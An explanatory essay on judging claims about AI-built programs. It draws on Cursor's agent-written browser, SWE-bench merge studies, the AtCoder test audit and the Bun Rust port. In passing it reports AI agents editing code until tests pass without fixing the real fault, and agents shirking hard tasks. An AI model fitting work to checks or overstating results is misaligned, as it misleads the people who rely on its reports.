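# Judging Whether AI-Generated Programs and Other Works Achieve What Is Claimed for Them

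## What is being claimed when an AI-built artifact is called a success

AI systems now produce whole programs, mathematical proofs, research papers, games and pictures, and the people who run these systems often announce the results as successes. Some of these claims do not hold up when outsiders check them. A program may fail to start on anyone else's computer, or a large speed-up may disappear when someone else measures it. Checking these claims takes methods from software testing and experimental science and, for creative work, some habits of criticism.

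An *artifact* is something an AI system produced, such as a program, proof, dataset, paper, design, game, text or image. A *claim* is what somebody asserts about the artifact, including how it was made and what it is supposed to show. A *test oracle* is whatever is used to judge if an output is right, such as an expected answer, a trusted program, a rule, or a person who looks at the result. Each oracle answers only a limited question. For example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can show whether the code builds, but not whether the finished program displays a web page properly.

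People who argue over an AI-built artifact are often testing different claims about it. This happened in January 2026 with a web browser that the software company Cursor announced. The code was public, and a critic, a sympathetic tester and the engineer in charge all published accounts within about two weeks, so readers can follow the argument in detail.

### Cursor's browser

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (14 January 2026), Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, described experiments in which hundreds of AI agents worked on a single program at once. An agent here is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, without a person approving each step. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin gave them the goal of "building a web browser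 from scratch" and reported that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The post included a link to the code and a video of the browser's output. Lin remarked that the output might seem like a simple screenshot, but that building a browser from scratch is extremely difficult. Lin concluded more generally that the answer to whether autonomous coding can be scaled by adding agents was more optimistic than the team had expected.

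Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more definite on the social network X. Commenters quoted the post in a Hacker News discussion that opens with a remark by pavlov. Truell wrote that Cursor had built a browser with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model. It had more than three million lines of code, Truell said, and its rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees) was written from scratch. "It kind of works!" Truell added, but conceded that it was very far from matching established engines. The post drew over six million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

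Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes reported trying to build the code in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The compiler stopped with 34 errors and 94 warnings. embedding-shapes then checked the last 100 commits, the saved revisions of the project, and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Several recent runs of the project's automated checks had also failed. Cursor had given no build instructions and had not marked any revision as known to work, so an outsider could not tell which version had produced the pictures.

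Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that the harness, the software that starts the agents and coordinates their work, sometimes leaves the code incomplete before it converges. He had now merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Build instructions were also available by 19 January. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes following them on a Mac and getting a working browser window. The tab had a garbled name. Google's home page looked mostly right, except that the buttons had the wrong styling and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He still called the result very impressive.

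So "it does not compile" and "it opens Google" were both true of different revisions, within a few days of each other. The check of 100 commits is strong evidence about the code a visitor could download on 16 January, but weaker evidence for embedding-shapes' suggestion that the browser had seemingly never built at all. After interviewing Lin, Willison (2026) noted in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that the browser, named FastRender, had nearly 30,000 commits, so the check covered about a third of one percent of them. Lin also told Willison that the team had deliberately let agents commit small errors, because requiring every revision to compile would have slowed everything down. At the peak rate Lin later reported, around 1,000 commits an hour, the agents would produce 100 commits in six minutes. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter, writing from memory, placed a compiling version about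 an hour before the announcement.

### One announcement, several claims

An announcement like Cursor's combines several claims that can be true or false independently. The table lists each claim with a possible oracle.

| Part of the claim | In the browser case | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | The public code compiles and opens a window | The compiler, on a named revision |
| It does the job | Simple websites render quickly and largely correctly | The same pages in an established browser, and a clock |
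| It does the job well | Cursor claimed little here and conceded a large gap to established browsers | Measures of speed, reliability and ease of change |
| It works by the stated means | The rendering engine is from scratch, with its own JavaScript engine | The list of outside libraries, and a check of which code actually executes |
| The stated maker made it | Agents worked for a week without interruption | The commit history and the agents' logs |
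| It supports a general conclusion | Adding agents is a way to build large software | A comparison with fewer agents on the same task |

A program can run without doing its job, as another of Cursor's experiments shows. Its agents were also writing a clone of Excel. A participant in the discussion that pavlov opened got the clone to run and found some 700,000 lines of code, including what seemed to be a full implementation of Excel's macro language. But the program was unusable because the keyboard focus jumped about during typing and cells went back to old values. Somebody else had counted 247 successes among 160,469 runs of the clone's automated checks. The runs were failing because the account had reached its spending limit, so the count is no guide to the quality of the code.

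The browser did better. Willison's two pages fit Truell's claim that pages render "largely correctly", although two pages are a very small sample of the web. Truell's claim that they render "quickly" is more doubtful. In the interview with Willison, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and Willison found all of them usable if a little slow to display. A developer who had spent two hours repairing an earlier version reportedly waited a minute for some pages.

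The most systematic evidence on the quality of the work is Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). The company rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimated that a change to this code would take about four times as long as a comparable change to four-star code. Software Improvement Group sells the tool it used, and it examined the code's structure without testing how well the browser follows web standards. Still, Oliver Medhurst reached a compatible view in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Medhurst thought it impressive that the browser somewhat works, but called it bloated and definitely not a good engine, because two other independent browser projects, Servo and Ladybird, do much more with much less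 code. These findings don't contradict Cursor, which had presented the browser as an experiment, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who took the announcement as a reason to hand a commercial product to a swarm of agents.

The angriest dispute was over the words "from scratch". The Hacker News commenter nindalf found html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs in the list of outside libraries that Cursor's browser used. The first two read a page's HTML and its styling rules, and rquickjs connects to an existing JavaScript engine. Because html5ever and cssparser belong to the browser engine Servo, nindalf concluded that Cursor's browser was just a more complicated version of Servo.

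That went too far. Lin replied that the agents had written the browser's internal model of the page, the logic that combines styling rules, several kinds of layout and the painting code. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, wrote that Cursor's browser did use Taffy for flexbox and grid layout, but that the older block and inline layout seemed to be custom code. The developer also pointed out that Servo lays out Google's home page better than Cursor's browser did in its posted screenshot. Willison had similarly argued that the glitches were too obvious for a program that merely wraps a mature engine. A badly connected wrapper could have glitches too, so this is only suggestive, but it agrees with what Taffy's developer saw in the code. This evidence concerns only layout. HTML parsing still came from a borrowed library, as nindalf had found, even though Truell had listed it among the features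 of a from-scratch engine.

Truell had also listed a custom JavaScript engine. The repository contained code for one, in a folder that Lin described as a copy of a personal JavaScript parser project. But a commenter who opened a standard test page in the repaired build saw a request to enable JavaScript, and Lin confirmed to Willison that JavaScript was off. One of the agents had put it behind a switch while work on the engine continued. Truell's sentence was therefore accurate about the engine if it listed components in the code, but not if it meant that the browser could run a page's scripts.

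Lin conceded on Hacker News that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and suggested that "from scratch" might reasonably permit any library that other major browsers also use. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up published on 5 February, Lin called the borrowed libraries an oversight in the instructions. The agents had been told to build the browser from scratch, but not which libraries were off limits. Lin wrote that specifying this in a later run corrected the problem.

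embedding-shapes noticed that the author names and email addresses in the commit history changed around the point where the code began to compile, and suspected that a person had patched it by hand. Lin's claim in February was narrower than Truell's in January. Lin said the agents had made "the vast majority of the commits" and that their work was "almost entirely runnable without human intervention". Those statements are compatible with a week in which nobody touched the system, followed by some human repair, and so is the word "uninterrupted", which describes only the run.

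### Three meanings of a successful experiment

Cursor called the project an experiment, which makes "success" more ambiguous. Someone who says such an experiment succeeded may mean that the artifact works, that the result supports a wider thesis, or that the trial gave an informative answer to the question behind it, whether or not the artifact works.

Lin defended the browser mostly as a source of information, telling Willison that it was "just the research example or objective" and that the real aim was to study how many agents can work together. Lin had given a similar reason before the criticism, opening the January announcement by saying that the goal was to understand how far agentic coding could go.

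Some of Cursor's earlier attempts failed in ways that were informative in this sense. In the first multi-agent design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Lin reported that agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and that twenty of them slowed to the throughput of one to three. They also avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. The design was hopeless for building a browser, but the team got a clear answer about agents without a hierarchy and went on to separate planning from execution. An early version of the browser also failed. It could display simple pages without JavaScript, but its architecture was unfit to grow into a full browser. Lin traced the fault to the initial specification, and the team learned something about how to write instructions.

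Anyone whose project fails can say "we learned a lot", because almost any failure teaches somebody something. This defence carries weight when the researchers stated their question beforehand and a different outcome would have led them to act differently. The shared file meets at least the second condition, since the team abandoned it.

Cursor's critic embedding-shapes provided the opposite case, a working artifact that does not support the thesis. Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes built a browser in three days, working alone with one coding agent. It had 20,000 lines of Rust, against roughly 1.6 million in Cursor's FastRender, also written in Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) tested the browser on 27 January with the same blog as before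 and found everything in the right place apart from one missing image.

Even if every complaint about FastRender had been mistaken, and it had compiled on the first day and displayed those pages without a fault, it would have been poor evidence that a basic browser needs thousands of agents, because one agent steered by a skilled person got about as far with simple pages. Lin recounts that before Cursor tried large numbers of agents, it already had a system that could build a simple browser without JavaScript. Lin moved to many agents in the belief that a single one would be prohibitively slow at building a complete engine, which may be right. A test of that belief would give the same goal to one agent, to ten and to a thousand, and compare the resulting browsers. Lin reports that the final system scales linearly in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but this measures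 how much text the agents process, and processing more text does not necessarily produce a more complete browser.

The small browser does not refute Cursor either, because a person steered its agent throughout, whereas Lin says nobody could steer the swarm once it had started. Lin's narrower claim, that hundreds of agents can work on one codebase for weeks and make real progress, holds up reasonably well given the 19 January build. The evidence does not support the stronger idea many readers took away, that large numbers of agents made a browser possible.

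### Implied claims, and why the wording comes first

embedding-shapes did not accuse Cursor of a false statement. The complaint was that Lin had written about building a browser, shown pictures and spoken of extreme difficulty without ever saying whether the thing worked or how to run it. Truell had said on X that it kind of worked. A fact-checker who read only the company's blog would have found hardly any claim to test, and one who read only X would have found several.

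A picture of a rendered web page is evidence that some revision of the code, on some machine, once produced that image. A viewer who sees the picture next to a link to some code will assume that the linked code produces the page. The picture does not establish this, nor does it establish that other pages work or that the page appeared in a reasonable time.

A line count measures volume, though readers take it as a measure of achievement. Even as a measure of volume, it is unstable. Lin gave over one million lines for the browser, Truell over three million, and Willison about 1.6 million. The counts differ partly because of what they include, such as copies of other people's libraries. Software Improvement Group converted the code into about 110 person-years of work at average productivity. This figure doesn't measure the code's value, because bloated code gets a higher figure than compact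 code that does the same job.

Wording also changes as other people repeat it. In Truell's post, "It ran uninterrupted for one week" came directly after the sentence about building a browser, and "it" presumably meant the system of agents. In the headline of Goldman's *Fortune* article, the swarm built and ran a browser for a week with no human help. R&D World later reported that the agents needed six days and wrote 1.3 million lines, and still described the browser as "from scratch". On 12 February, after Lin had conceded the point about libraries, Cursor's product announcement *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) referred to the project as "how Cursor built a web browser".

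For these reasons, anyone who wants to check such a result should first write down the exact claim being tested, with its source and date, and define any vague terms. For the browser, this would have meant naming a revision and an operating system, choosing the pages it had to display and the time allowed, listing the permitted libraries, and saying whether a person could repair the code. If the checker leaves these details open until the results are in, either side can change the standard. A defender can redefine "from scratch" to allow whatever libraries were found in the code, and a critic who first objected that the code does not compile can object, once it does, that the browser is not as good as Chrome.

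Some claims of success are worded in a way that makes them hard to test. One participant in the discussion that pavlov opened described an AI-written replacement for a standard text-searching library, which its author advertised as "up to 3-3000x+ faster". The participant's own benchmarks did not show the advertised speed, and another user reported that the replacement was slower than the original. Yet it is hard to name a measurement that would contradict the advertisement, because "up to" removes the lower limit and the plus sign removes the upper one.

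embedding-shapes did fix a standard in the original critique, and it was a modest one: a browser experiment should compile on a supported set of tools and display a trivial HTML file. The public code failed that standard on 16 January and met it by 19 January. In the discussion afterwards embedding-shapes also supplied a sentence that Cursor could have used without provoking any critique. It was that autonomous agents had run for weeks and produced millions of lines of code, and that the result kind of looks like a browser and kind of runs.

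## What passing tests shows

A browser could meet embedding-shapes' standard by displaying one trivial page and still fail on almost any other, because a test covers only what somebody thought to try. The same is true of much larger test suites, including those companies cite when they announce that an AI system has solved a programming task.

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test oracle specifies. A test suite is a collection of such tests. Suppose someone claims that an AI-written program can sort any list of numbers. If the program returns 3, 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3, the claim is false, however many other lists it sorts correctly. If it returns the right order, the claim has survived one attempt to refute it, but the program may still fail on the next list. A *false pass* is a wrong program that a check accepts.

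A failed test refutes the claim only if the input is one the program is claimed to handle, the expected answer is correct, and the machinery that runs the test works. The failed runs on Cursor's Excel clone did not meet the last condition, because a spending limit had caused them.

### What 300 passes in a row establish

If the claim is only that a program rarely fails, a run of tests with no failures can support it by putting an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this chance is about 4.9%, so a tester who sees all 300 pass can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call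 the rule of three.

By the rule of three, strong claims of reliability require many tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A tester would need 30,000 demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence in that figure, and about 46,000 to reach 99%. A failure rate of 1% takes far fewer tests to support but is poor for most software. A database with that rate would give about ten wrong answers in every thousand queries.

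The rule also depends on how the tester picks the inputs. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real operation. Engineers call the pattern of real use the *operational profile*. A tester who tried a browser on three hundred randomly chosen blog posts would learn something about how it handles blogs but very little about how it handles online shops. A new program may not have a known operational profile yet, and people who announce AI-built programs seldom describe one.

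The usual calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the program stays the same throughout. Three hundred queries that differ only in a customer's name may amount to little more than one test. If the AI repairs the program after a failed test and all 300 inputs then pass, the calculation doesn't apply to that second run, because the AI has fitted the program to those inputs. The tester has to draw new ones.

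### How far a pass should raise confidence

Developers choose the inputs for most test suites by hand, often to guard against a particular bug, so the inputs are not a random sample of real use. To interpret a pass on such a suite, one needs to know how often wrong programs also pass it.

Take 100 AI-written programs, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The 60 right programs all pass the suite, and so do 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 12. Of the 72 programs that pass, 60 are right. Someone who gave a program a 0.6 probability of being right before the test should therefore raise it to 0.83 afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

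P(right | pass) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.83

Now suppose the AI could run the suite while it worked and kept editing until every test passed. Some of its edits fix the underlying error, but others fix only the cases in the suite. If 90% of the 40 wrong programs now pass, 36 wrong programs pass along with the 60 right ones, and the probability that a passing program is right is 60/96, or 0.63. That is barely above the 0.60 before testing, so a pass gives an outsider almost no evidence that the program is right. This can happen even if the AI doesn't deliberately game the tests, because it used them to guide its edits.

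The same feedback may also have helped the AI get more programs right, in which case the starting figure should be higher than 0.6. But the evidence for a higher figure has to come from something other than the pass, such as a *holdout*, a set of tests that the AI can't see while it works. If 30% of the 36 remaining wrong programs pass the holdout, then passing it raises the probability that a program is right from 0.63 to about 0.85.

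*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on testing and running AI coding agents, gives three conditions for treating a benchmark score as evidence of what a model can do. The benchmark has to resemble the work in question, the solution must not depend on earlier exposure to the answers, and the oracle, which decides what passes, has to reject wrong artifacts. Checking the last condition requires programs that passed, not just a list of passes, and another way of finding out which of them are wrong.

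### Patches that passed the tests and failed review

Another way is to ask the people who maintain the software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for a widely cited benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). The benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI writes a patch (a change to the project's code) for each issue, and an automated grader counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes its tests.

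METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though it concedes they could sometimes have guessed.

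The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Review is evidently inconsistent, and the maintainers might have accepted some of the rejected AI patches on another day. METR corrected for this by dividing the AI's merge rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The corrected merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points before the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the inconsistency.

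Not all of the rejected patches are false passes. Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, which includes bad style and departures from the project's conventions, and such a patch may still fix the bug. Other patches were false passes because they broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor but also had more patches with functional errors, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality.

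METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could normally revise after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and they worked on old issues without their usual automated checks. METR also found that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that led the field when they were released.

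The models in METR's study are also old by now. Joel Becker, a co-author, pointed out on X that capabilities which double every few months soon close even large gaps. By 1 September 2026 the best score on the benchmark had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the company had stopped running new models on it. That score doesn't show how many of the newer patches a maintainer would merge. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its own benchmark, which judges solutions on more than tests. Its tasks are different from METR's, so the two sets of figures can't show whether the gap has narrowed, but they do suggest that strong models still lose many points when a benchmark requires more than passing tests.

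### Searching for the input that breaks a program

Human review is slow, and the 68% figure shows how much reviewers can disagree with earlier decisions. A failing input is better evidence because anyone can rerun the program on it. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (August 2026) used AI agents to look for such inputs in an audit of AtCoder, a programming contest site that uses a hidden official test suite to decide which submissions to accept.

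Human contestants wrote these programs, so the audit is evidence about test suites, not about the quality of AI-written code. The audit has an advantage over METR's study in that there was little room to argue about what counts as wrong, because each contest problem specifies exactly which inputs are legal and the researchers kept only problems with one right output for every input.

For each of 106 problems, an agent received the problem statement and one accepted solution, but could not see the official tests or the submissions under audit. It had to build a set of up to 50 inputs that would expose any subtly wrong program. On every problem, the agent made inputs aimed at a trap in the problem's logic, such as a special case that a hasty reader would miss. On nearly all of them, it also tried extremes, including the largest permitted size and lists of equal values. On about half, it wrote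 a small program to generate random inputs in bulk. The agent also wrote wrong solutions, and on 103 problems it ran one of them beside the accepted solution to find an input on which their outputs differed. Such an input has a fair chance of exposing the same mistake in someone else's program.

The researchers then ran 20,375 accepted submissions on these inputs. They counted an output as an error only if it differed from the majority answer of eight accepted solutions and a separate program, written from the problem statement alone, confirmed that the input was legal. After these and further checks, they were left with 589 submissions, from 74 of the 106 problems, that were demonstrably wrong even though the official suites had accepted them.

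Tiny inputs were enough to trigger some of the errors. One program that looks for repeated pieces of text returned 0 instead of 1 for the two-letter string "aa". Another returned 3 instead of 2 when the whole input was the number 3. A third crashed on an input of three small numbers because it wrote past the end of a table. A hidden test suite written by experts had missed all three errors.

The researchers also found an error in their own audit. On one problem, they had used the agent's inputs to flag 123 submissions. When they ran the same inputs on a pool of 200 accepted submissions, the majority agreed with the flagged programs rather than with the eight reference solutions, so the researchers withdrew all 123 flags. If they had relied on the reference solutions alone, more than a sixth of their findings would have been false.

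The 589 submissions are 2.9% of those audited, but this is not an error rate for AtCoder, because the audit covered only the first 200 accepted submissions for each problem. The count is also a minimum for the sample, since it comes from one agent and five agents together found 906. Still, the official suites exposed 93.6% of a separate set of programs already known to be wrong, slightly more than any of the agents did.

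Random inputs did worse, exposing 82.7% of the known wrong programs with the same limit of 50 inputs. In a smaller experiment on another set of problems, random inputs exposed few new errors after the early ones, while the agent's inputs kept exposing more. Random inputs drawn from real use let a tester put an upper limit on the failure rate, but a directed search is better at finding rare errors. A program that survives a directed search has passed a harder test, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply because the search doesn't choose inputs in proportion to their use.

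### Tests written by the AI that wrote the program

People who announce an AI-built program often report how many tests it passes, and in many cases the AI also wrote those tests. In February 2026, kiankyars described using six AI agents, two each from Claude, Codex and Gemini, to build a database engine modelled on SQLite, a small database used in many phones and web browsers. The engine had about 19,000 lines of code, compared with 576,000 in another AI rewrite of SQLite, and passed 282 tests, all written by AI.

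A commenter on the LessWrong post *building sqlite with a small swarm* pointed out two elementary errors in the new database engine. In SQL, the language for querying databases, NULL stands for a missing value, and joining NULL to text should give NULL. The engine joined NULL to "hello" and returned "NULLhello". It also crashed when checking whether NULL is greater than 5. Both are ordinary cases, since missing values are part of everyday database work.

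The 3/n rule should not be used to estimate the engine's failure rate from its 282 passes and no failures, because the agents chose their own test inputs instead of drawing them from real use. The rule would put the rate below about 1.1%, but the reader's two queries exposed failures that the tests had missed. The oracle was probably sound, since kiankyars had told the agents to test their work against the real SQLite, which would have returned the right answer to both queries. Apparently no test included either query.

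kiankyars had not claimed much. The post called the engine a "simulacrum" of SQLite's architecture and predicted that it would fail the official tests. After readers asked whether it worked, kiankyars ran it on an outside collection of queries. It passed 64 of them, and most of the failures in a file of more than a thousand came from parts of SQL that the engine did not support. This was a far more informative result than the 282 passes, because it told readers which part of the language worked.

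Another commenter thought the remedy was more tests, and suggested that around 9,200, the size of a public test suite for HTML parsers, might make it hard to find an error by hand. SQLite's developers have more than 50,000 distinct cases in each of two suites, and 590 times as much test code as program code. More tests help, but less so if they all come from the same understanding of the task. If a model misreads a requirement, it may write the same mistake into both the program and the test, and the program will then pass.

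Xie and colleagues found this kind of shared error in another part of their study, where they had AI-written solutions vote on the correct outputs for recent contest problems. In 15 cases, more solutions gave a particular wrong answer than gave the correct one, which three accepted human solutions had produced. On one AtCoder problem, an AI-written checking program was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the faulty submissions it was supposed to judge. The researchers discovered this only by working out the answer by brute force.

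AI-written tests can also reject correct programs. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write test suites for 619 programming tasks and ran the suites on 82,579 patches, which they had sorted into right and wrong with the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.20% of the right ones. Its suites reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly on just 9.21% of the tasks, the best result of the twelve agents. That standard is severe, since each task had more than 130 patches on average, but rejecting about half of the right patches is a serious weakness by any standard.

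If the earlier example of 60 right and 40 wrong programs is recalculated with these rates, a pass raises the probability that a program is right from 0.6 to about 0.87, higher than with the invented suite. But a failure may lower it only to 0.46, because the suite rejects so many right programs. With tests of this kind, somebody has to investigate a failure before treating it as proof that the program is wrong.

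One task shows how a correct patch can fail. The issue asked for a fix to the web server Caddy, which would not start when a particular setting listed several addresses. The AI's test also required an error message when the setting was empty. The issue had not asked for this, so the test rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The same test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check although the issue doesn't mention it. It therefore accepted a patch that was "wrong" only by a standard the AI had no way of knowing. Some of the disagreements that Lu and colleagues count as errors may be of this kind.

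AI-written tests can still be useful. The agents in the AtCoder audit came within 1.7 percentage points of expert-written suites on known errors. Their task was to break other people's programs, they could consult a solution known to work, and the researchers checked each finding by other means. A claimant can create similar conditions by having a separate agent write the tests from the specification, without access to the program, and having a person check a sample of the expected answers.

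### Coverage and mutation testing

An outsider who receives a program with its tests can also examine the tests. The simplest measure is *coverage*, the share of the program that the tests execute. *Statement coverage* counts the lines that run at least once. *Branch coverage* is stricter and counts the decisions that go both ways during testing.

SQLite's developers explain the difference between statement coverage and branch coverage with a line of code that adds one to d if a is greater than b and c is not 25. A single test that reaches this line gives it full statement coverage, even if the condition is false and d never changes. Full branch coverage takes at least three tests: one in which a is not greater than b, one in which a is greater than b but c equals 25, and one in which both conditions hold. The developers maintain 100% branch coverage of SQLite's core, and they describe the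 measurement as a test of the test suite.

Low coverage is informative because code that no test has run could contain any error. High coverage is weaker evidence because it shows that the tests ran the code, but not that they would have detected a wrong result.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where an issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The accepted human patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. An AI patch without the conversion passed this test, which ran every line of the patch's password-handling code, but the patch would have failed on a password stored as a number. Twenty-five AI patches passed with this omission. One could object that Yu and colleagues' stronger test adds a requirement,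 since the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, but the omission still matters to a user who has one.

*Mutation testing* is a way to find this kind of weakness. The tester makes a small deliberate change to a working program, such as deleting the conversion in the Django patch, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, the suite has missed the change. The tester repeats this with many changes and counts how many the suite detects. SQLite's developers use a script that alters the branch instructions in the compiled program one at a time.

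Some mutations survive for harmless reasons. SQLite has a function that sorts table names into groups so that it can find them faster. If a mutation puts every name in the same group, SQLite still gives correct answers but takes slightly longer. No test of correctness should fail, so the developers have to mark such places by hand for the script to skip. Somebody therefore has to examine a surviving mutation, because it doesn't by itself prove that the test suite is bad.

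Yu and colleagues combined the two methods to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They found the lines that affect a patch or depend on it, and had a language model write tests for those that no existing test reached. Then they asked a model to write faulty versions of the correct patch that would still pass the tests. Three models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the original. A model then wrote a new test to reject each faulty version that passed, and loosened any test that an equivalent version failed.

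The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Because language models wrote the new tests and helped decide which patches were equivalent, some of these rejections are probably mistaken, as in the study by Lu and colleagues. Still, the result fits METR's finding that a good part of the patches maintainers refused were functionally wrong. The rejection rate is also well below the half that maintainers refused in METR's study, as one would expect if many of the other refusals were about code quality, though the two studies looked at different patches.

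Both methods start from code that exists, so neither is good at finding code that is missing. If the small database engine had no code for joining NULL to text, a coverage tool had no line to report as untested, and mutation testing had no line to alter. Omissions seem to be common. When an AI model labeled the 589 errors in the AtCoder audit, its most common label was a missing special case, which it gave to 97 of them, although a second model often disagreed with the labels.

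SQLite's tests already had full branch coverage when a new generation of fuzzers appeared in 2014. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs, found many problems in SQLite for a while. Most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar faults, but the researcher Manuel Rigger built some that could detect wrong answers. He found many such errors, mostly in obscure conversions between data types. The developers still maintain full coverage, but they now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing and run about 500 million cases a day.

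## Exact comparison, self-checking answers and machine-checked proof

Nobody can write down the expected answers for 500 million fuzzing inputs a day, but a trusted program that does the same job as the one being tested can supply them. In *differential testing*, a tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Anthropic used GCC, an established compiler, this way when its agents wrote their own compiler. Unless the specification permits both results, a difference means that at least one program is wrong, and the tester has to find out which.

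Agreement is harder to interpret, because the two programs may share a mistake. A new program passes if it copies a bug from the trusted one, and looks faulty if it corrects the bug. Like any test, the comparison can also miss errors if it covers too narrow a range of inputs. Both problems occurred in 2026, when AI agents translated Bun, a widely used program, from one programming language to another.

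### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and grew tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 1,448 files into Rust, and that the result went into the main version of the code on 14 May, after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

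Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions, which Willison (2026) calls a crucial factor in the rewrite. The tests had already been used to check the Zig version, so in practice the suite compared old and new on a fixed set of inputs. This isn't strictly differential testing, because each test contains its own expected answer. The suite made 1,386,826 individual checks, or assertions, on Debian Linux, about 1.26 million on macOS and about 1.01 million on Windows. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on every platform with no tests deleted or skipped, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running.

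The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now didn't), all of which the team has fixed. One involved UTF-16, an encoding that stores text in units of two bytes. If a text ended with a leftover single byte, the Zig version ignored that byte and returned the rest, while the Rust version crashed. Running both versions on short UTF-16 texts of every byte length would have exposed the difference, but apparently none of the million assertions tested a text with an odd number of bytes.

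Another regression involved an error in the trusted program, the Zig version. The agents had left a temporary value in the new code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version, where the higher limit had kept it from occurring. On any smaller project, the two versions would have behaved the same.

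A third fault appeared only in the release build, the version that users receive. The Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, which Zig executes in every build. Rust omits its nearest equivalent from release builds, so the work was skipped and a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some projects. A comparison therefore has to use the build that people will run.

Sumner also reports that the forthcoming version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that reproduce in the last Zig release. A tester who ran both versions on the inputs that trigger those bugs would see up to 128 differences. The new version would be right each time, but the tester couldn't tell from the comparison alone whether a difference was a fix or a regression.

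The agents kept working until every test passed, so the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on tests withheld from them would be. But they were translating file by file rather than inventing a program to fit the tests, which left less room for code that does no more than pass them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since a release of 17 June. Three weeks later Sumner wrote that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is evidence from real use, but in only one application, and Sumner gives no crash rates for before and after. The team has also fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

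### Rebuilding a program byte for byte

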